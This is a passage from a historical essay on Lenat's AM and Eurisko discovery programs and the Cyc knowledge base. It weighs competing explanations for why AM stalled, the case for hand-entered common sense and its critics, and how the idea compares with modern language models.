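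Haase took up the question by building his own version, Cyrano. He worked from Lenat's publications, some conversations with him and a few hours using Eurisko. His prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1986) calls Lenat and Brown's analysis correct but incomplete.

He objects that short definitions make some discoveries too easy to need explaining. By his count, AM's first definition of multiplication was one edit away from its starting concepts and the operation that gives a number's divisors was only five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was impressed instead that AM defined numbers and primes and then used them as the terms of its next ideas. A discovery program keeps changing the space it searches, so Lisp's initial fit with mathematics may not last.

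Haase therefore asked whether the program could build on what each heuristic produced. Some of AM's heuristics pass this test easily. One restricts an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs, which yields another operation that AM can restrict again or combine with others. AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes.

CANONIZE looks general but does not pass. Haase found that it recognised only the effects of a few changes to lists, such as reordering, adding or replacing elements. Once it has reduced a list to a row of identical Ts, almost nothing is left to reorder or replace, so it cannot take its own output any further. Haase thought this had contributed significantly to AM's stall. Cyrano's version instead keeps the classes themselves, such as the class of all five-element lists, and carries the list operations over to them, so that joining lists becomes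 addition. Haase hoped it would go on to group numbers and discover modular arithmetic, in which numbers with the same remainder count as the same, but as of 1987 it had not done so.

Haase says that AM used CANONIZE only once, for the leap to numbers, but the 1976 log shows that AM had also applied it three tasks earlier, to the weakened equality that compares only the types of structures. This produced a set of 12 objects, mostly empty structures such as (BAG) and (VECTOR). The earlier use hardly affects his argument, since these structures contain even less than the rows of Ts.

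His account and Lenat's are compatible. Long definitions would gradually lower the hit rate in every direction, while a CANONIZE that cannot be reused would block one kind of step, from one sort of object to a more abstract one. AM continued for some time after that step, through divisors, primes and unique factorisation, so the blockage did not stop it immediately, but it may be why AM never made a second step of the same size.

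### Dietterich: a space dense in interesting concepts

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, offered a simpler explanation, suggesting that AM's operations for creating concepts generate a space so dense in interesting mathematics that almost any search of it would succeed. Heuristics would then save some time but make no difference in principle. Another notation would have worked as well as Lisp, because AM rarely edited the text of definitions.

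As evidence he cited work by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. Shen devised a set of operators and applied them by brute force, without changing the internal text of the starting concepts. They produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squares, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and repeated exponentiation. This is a serious challenge to Lenat and Brown's argument, because Shen obtained much of AM's arithmetic without mutating any Lisp. But he chose his operators when AM's discoveries were already famous, and Dietterich doesn't say which concepts the program started from. If they included numbers, the program skipped a step that had required an edit in AM.

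Dietterich is probably right that such edits were rare. An appendix to the AM thesis, preserved on SAILDART, describes a more typical way of making concepts. AM looked for sets in which every pair of members stands in the same relation, and tried the few relations it had. It got all sets from the relation that always holds, the empty set from the one that never holds, and sets with a single member from equality. This only requires putting known relations into a fixed pattern. AM also produced addition, multiplication and factoring by combining, repeating and inverting operations. But the numbers these operations work on came from a rare edit to the equality test, so the edits mattered more than their rarity suggests.

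The disagreement is also narrower than Dietterich suggests. Lenat had written that "the denseness of useful mathematical concepts appears crucial", and that the density depends on both the operators and the representation. Useful concepts were much sparser in other fields. In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. In a simulation of biological evolution, random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics progressed rapidly. Heuristics clearly mattered in those cases, but they may still have mattered little in elementary mathematics.

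Dietterich expected brute force to need only polynomially more computation than AM's guided search, meaning that the extra computation would grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Haase's analysis supports this for a single round of combination but not for many. AM's 115 starting concepts form about 13,000 ordered pairs. If a program combined every pair in one way and kept all the results, the second round would have about 178 million pairs to try. Brute force can therefore cover the first steps into arithmetic, but it would have trouble following AM much further unless it discarded most of its results.

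The experiments in Lenat's thesis come closest to testing these explanations, although he designed them for another purpose. When every other task was chosen at random, AM slowed by a factor of two, as one would expect if the random tasks had contributed nothing, so this result is weak evidence that the ranking hardly mattered. The random tasks also came from the agenda, so some heuristic had already proposed each of them. AM slowed but did not stop when Lenat gave all concepts the same initial worth, which is better evidence for Dietterich's explanation.

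The experiment with added geometry concepts doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because geometry is also mathematics and Lenat wrote the new definitions in Lisp. AM's failure to reach numbers without equality is evidence against the idea that a high density of good concepts was enough by itself, since one might then have expected AM to reach numbers by another route.

To settle the matter, someone would have to run AM's concept-creating operations from the original starting concepts without the heuristics, and then again with the definitions in a different notation. In October 1987 Dietterich wrote that he was testing his hypothesis experimentally, but gave no results.

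## From Eurisko to Cyc: the case that common-sense knowledge was missing

Lenat soon moved on from the representation explanation. By the mid-1980s he thought AM and Eurisko had stalled because they knew too little about the world, and he spent the rest of his career putting such knowledge into a third program, Cyc, largely by hand. He had once hoped that programs like Eurisko would make this hand work unnecessary.

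In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) called knowledge acquisition the central problem in building expert systems, the programs that apply a specialist's rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. An engineer interviewed the specialist and typed in the answers. This was slow because specialists seldom think explicitly about their rules of thumb and almost never publish them, and Lenat doubted that a better interface would fix it. His long-range alternative was to "sever the umbilicus entirely" by letting the program discover the knowledge itself, without the engineer or the specialist. The program would use heuristics to explore new fields, find the further heuristics those fields needed, and eventually find better representations. He conceded that most fields still lacked something the plan required, often a way for the program to gather its own data.

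In 1980 Lenat already believed that the power of expert systems came from their knowledge, not their reasoning machinery. He later changed his view of where that knowledge could come from.

In his 1983 report on Eurisko, Lenat blamed representation, but in one passage he was already blaming missing knowledge, though only in one small field. Eurisko kept simple models of its users. From a command that a newcomer typed during start-up, it might infer that the person was impatient and had used other computers. It learned very little about people this way, which did not surprise Lenat, because the program had no deep model of the psychology of computer users.

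Two years later, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) extended the diagnosis beyond Eurisko. In *CYC*, they wrote that work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had convinced them that all three had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge.

### The argument of 1987

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, made this case most fully in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They wrote that Eurisko's ultimate limitation was the need to have a large part of "consensus reality" in the machine from the start, rather than computing time, which they had expected, or the need to learn new representations, which they had "hoped for". Consensus reality meant the facts that everybody knows and hardly anybody states, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases.

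Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and programs learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so the more they know, the faster they learn.
2. A program that knows little therefore learns slowly. It also has trouble telling which of its new generalisations will be useful.
3. AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods, but they started with very little knowledge, and this is what "ultimately doomed" them.
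4. All programs written so far know too little for learning to speed up, so learning cannot supply the missing knowledge.
5. People must therefore enter a large first stock by hand. After that the program can learn mostly by reading, and once it reaches the limits of what people know, it will have to go back to making discoveries.

They compared the two programs to a campfire that dies because it is small and too far from the nearest trees. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) made the same point, writing that most learning occurs at the fringe of what we already know. He estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old about a billion.

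The best evidence in the 1987 paper concerns specialist knowledge. Dendral, a program Feigenbaum had helped to create, works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, and the chemistry built into it reduces the number of structures it has to search. For one compound, the geometry of space alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to about 14.7 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrum cut it to about 1.3 million. Further chemistry removed some 200,000 more, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left only one.

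The argument for common sense rests on a separate claim, the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that in unexpected situations an intelligent program must fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with distant fields. For example, an engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use electronics, but can also switch it off and on, or hit it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for this hypothesis and said they would otherwise have called it a principle.

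### Whether Eurisko supports the conclusion

AM's history doesn't fit the first step well. AM nearly tripled its stock of concepts, so it should have been learning faster towards the end of a run, but it slowed down. One reply, based on the campfire comparison, is that only knowledge close to the new ideas speeds up learning, and AM had almost none about numbers. But Lenat gave that explanation in 1976, and it is a reason to give the program more mathematics rather than facts about water and diseases.

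Eurisko needed hand-built starting knowledge in each new field, and this is the strongest support for the 1987 diagnosis. For Traveller, Lenat and his colleagues added the 146 concepts and three heuristics for managing simulated battles, which were used to tell whether a battle was over, project the winner and check whether the fight was repeating itself. But most of the concepts describe things such as energy guns, meson screens and damage to the crew, which are not common sense. The geometry that Lenat once added to AM was not common sense either. Both cases show that the programs went further when people gave them specialist knowledge, as the Dendral figures suggest they would, but neither is evidence for or against the Breadth Hypothesis.

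In 1983, however, Lenat himself had counted Eurisko's lack of common sense as an advantage in Traveller, because it left the program without preconceptions. He wrote more generally that the fields most open to automated discovery seemed to be those with a large unexplored space of possibilities that need not match everyday intuition.

Other details in the same report make ignorance a less convincing explanation of the victory. The game's designers had also concluded, using a detailed mathematical model of fleet design (a linear program), that about twenty huge ships were best, so the conventional fleet was more than a prejudice borrowed from real navies. Eurisko also began with a preconception, since Lenat's starting fleet was close to that design, and the program moved away from it through simulation.

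The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. If Eurisko did best where everyday intuition is a poor guide, it may well have done badly where intuition is a good one. But the lack of common sense should then show mainly in fields such as medicine or human behaviour. It doesn't obviously explain why AM ran out of ideas in number theory, since longer definitions or a shortage of specific heuristics would explain that just as well.

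Lenat and Feigenbaum give no example of a task at which AM or Eurisko failed because it lacked an everyday fact, and Lenat reported no comparison of Eurisko with and without a body of such facts. Dietterich's complaint that Lenat's explanations had gone untested therefore applies to this explanation too. It applies with some force because Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 paper calls for experiments that can prove the experimenter wrong. They even count PUP5, a program Lenat wrote as a young man, among the self-deceptive exercises, because it was bound to produce the one program he had built it to produce.

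They responded to such doubts by setting out to build the knowledge base, which could show whether the job was feasible. Testing the diagnosis that Eurisko lacked common-sense knowledge would also have required running a discovery program on top of that knowledge base.

### What Cyc was meant to do

Cyc began in September 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its first purpose was to make expert systems less brittle. To illustrate brittleness, Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and concludes that it has measles.

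The team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, entering what each article stated and then, more importantly, what its writer had taken for granted. Lenat and colleagues write that the first article they worked on was three sentences about coke, the fuel made from coal. The article does not mention that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. The team moved each of these facts to the most general concept it applied to, so that a statement about coke became one about fuels or substances.

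A pair of sentences suggested by John McCarthy shows how much background knowledge a short text can require: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader infers that Wellington was alive at the time and had heard the news. To explain why he would have heard, the team needed the fact that news about famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. To explain why it spreads, they needed reasons for passing on news, such as curiosity and the wish to seem important, and they ended up drafting a tree of human goals.

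They expected the work to get easier as Cyc grew. An editor could copy a similar entry and change it instead of starting afresh, and Cyc would eventually suggest entries by analogy. If it contained a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, and an analogy between medicine and warfare, it could propose a matching rule about disease and fill in much of it.

The first milestone in the 1985 plan was about 10,000 frames (records like Eurisko's), covering one example of each of some 400 types of article. The longer-term aim was a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles. At a paragraph per person per day, the encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years. Under the plan, if the first milestone was still out of reach after a few years, the whole project would be rethought.

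By 1987 the target was just under a million frames, which would require 200 person-years of work, $50 million and about a decade. Lenat and Feigenbaum supported the target with three rough estimates. One multiplied the 30,000 articles by 30 frames each. Another, from Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which gives 800,000. The 200 person-years was lower than the 1,000 to 3,000 that Lenat, Minsky and others had estimated at a Stanford meeting in 1983.

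### Objections to writing common sense down

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, answered the 1987 paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, published in 1991 alongside an expanded version of the original. He criticized it from a "situated" approach to AI, in which a symbol's meaning depends on the surroundings and activity in which a system uses it. On that view, a list of facts detached from any use leaves out much of what makes them meaningful. He also thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had hurried past ontology, the question of what kinds of things there are, and wrote that they proposed to accomplish in a fairly short time "what others spend lives on".

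The team took a practical approach to ontology. If something was awkward to represent, they would add new kinds of slots until they could represent it easily, and they would use the encyclopedia to find which problems needed attention. Lenat later said that Cyc had to handle only the 99 per cent of cases that come up in everyday life. Like most people, it could not easily reason about a strange mathematical set of moments between three and four in the afternoon. He also reported that new facts were taking less and less work to enter, which he saw as a sign that the basic vocabulary was stabilizing.

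McCarthy favoured expressing common sense in logic, but he found the rival approaches "significantly compatible", partly because Cyc had begun to use more logic. He wrote this in *Conciliating approaches to AI* (1990), a draft filed among his papers.

*CYC*, a 1997 paper by the philosopher Jack Copeland, made Smith's worry about ontology more specific. Cyc treated a substance such as gold as the set of all its instances. Copeland objected that gold would still be the same substance if the world contained one more gold ring, whereas a set with one more member is a different set. He expected such shortcuts to do little harm in a small knowledge base but to cause trouble as it grew.

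Copeland's more telling example concerns a murder. An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda at close range. Cyc needs the rules that loaded guns normally stay loaded and that living people normally stay alive. If the gun stayed loaded, Freda is dead, but if she stayed alive, the gun must somehow have become unloaded. R. V. Guha, Lenat's main collaborator at the time, proposed that Cyc should prefer the story with the fewest changes that have no possible cause in its knowledge base. The knowledge base includes the fact that shooting people kills them, so Cyc concludes that Freda died. Copeland pointed out that this works only if the knowledge base lacks the fact that taking out the bullets unloads a gun. Once that fact is added, both changes have a known possible cause and the method no longer chooses between them.

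This is a problem for the 1987 argument as well as for Guha, because here adding a piece of common sense makes the program's reasoning worse. That counts against the idea that knowledge was the only thing missing, though it doesn't rule out a better method.

### What became of the project

Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually learn on its own and from online texts more cheaply than people could enter knowledge by hand. In 1989 he jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994. Cyc then had about half a million entries, and he expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. Lenat, who had started AM and Eurisko, looked forward to being "considered a learning researcher again" in the late 1990s.

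Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, still argued that the project might conclude within five years, though in a book of the same year they put its chances of success at 50 to 60 per cent. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. The count was still far below the forecast of about 50 million entries, though an axiom may not be the same unit as an entry.

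Cyc never reached the crossover. Lenat moved the project to his company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and worked on it until he died in 2023, by which time Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken around 2,000 person-years. That effort was ten times the 1987 estimate and in the middle of the range from the 1983 meeting. Cycorp found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help medical researchers query patient records. These applications were useful, but they were closer to ordinary expert systems than to the planned self-educating program.

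There is little sign that anyone used Cyc to resume Eurisko's open-ended discovery. The closest work on Cycorp's publication list is a 2015 paper, with Lenat as the last of six authors, about reading that produces and uses hypotheses in molecular biology. It fits the reading stage of the 1987 plan as much as the discovery stage.

Several later papers on the same list are about controlling search in very large knowledge bases, including ways for Cyc to learn which lines of inference are worth following. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had supposed that intelligent behaviour would need no sophisticated new control structure, though they also noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs. Lenat had given AM an agenda to deal with the problem of choosing a few promising steps from a vast number, and a large stock of knowledge seems to have made that problem bigger.

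In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" which showed, if nothing else, that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. He added that he had never managed to use Cyc himself.

### Common sense without hand entry

The case for Cyc combines the claim that a generally intelligent program needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge with the claim that people must enter the first large part of it by hand. Language models have since acquired much everyday knowledge by training on text, so the first claim can be true without the second.

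Lenat and Feigenbaum used sentences such as "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" to show the need for common sense. A reader has to know the sizes of boxes, writing pens and animal pens to see that "pen" has a different meaning in each. Current language models routinely handle such sentences without having been given a list of sizes. Most of their knowledge about the world comes from training to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Writers seldom state that the dead do not hear news, but a program that reflects this fact will better predict how a story continues.

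These models began reading without the hand-built knowledge that the 1987 plan said they would need first. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed a similar idea, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who hoped for a simple secret of intelligence. They had a better case for saying that hand entry was the fastest method in the 1980s, when neural networks were tiny and little text was available in digital form. But they were wrong to expect that it would remain a necessary first step.

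The claim that broad knowledge is needed has held up much better. Language models, which now handle unexpected requests in many fields, contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, while narrow expert systems stayed brittle. This doesn't settle what stopped Eurisko, because language models differ from it in nearly every other respect.

In July 2023, a month before he died, Lenat published his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argued that language models produce plausible statements without any guarantee of truth, whereas Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They recommended combining the two, so that Cyc would check the models' output and supply reliable statements to train them on. The models would generate possible new facts and rules for Cyc, taking over part of the work that its staff had been doing by hand since 1984.
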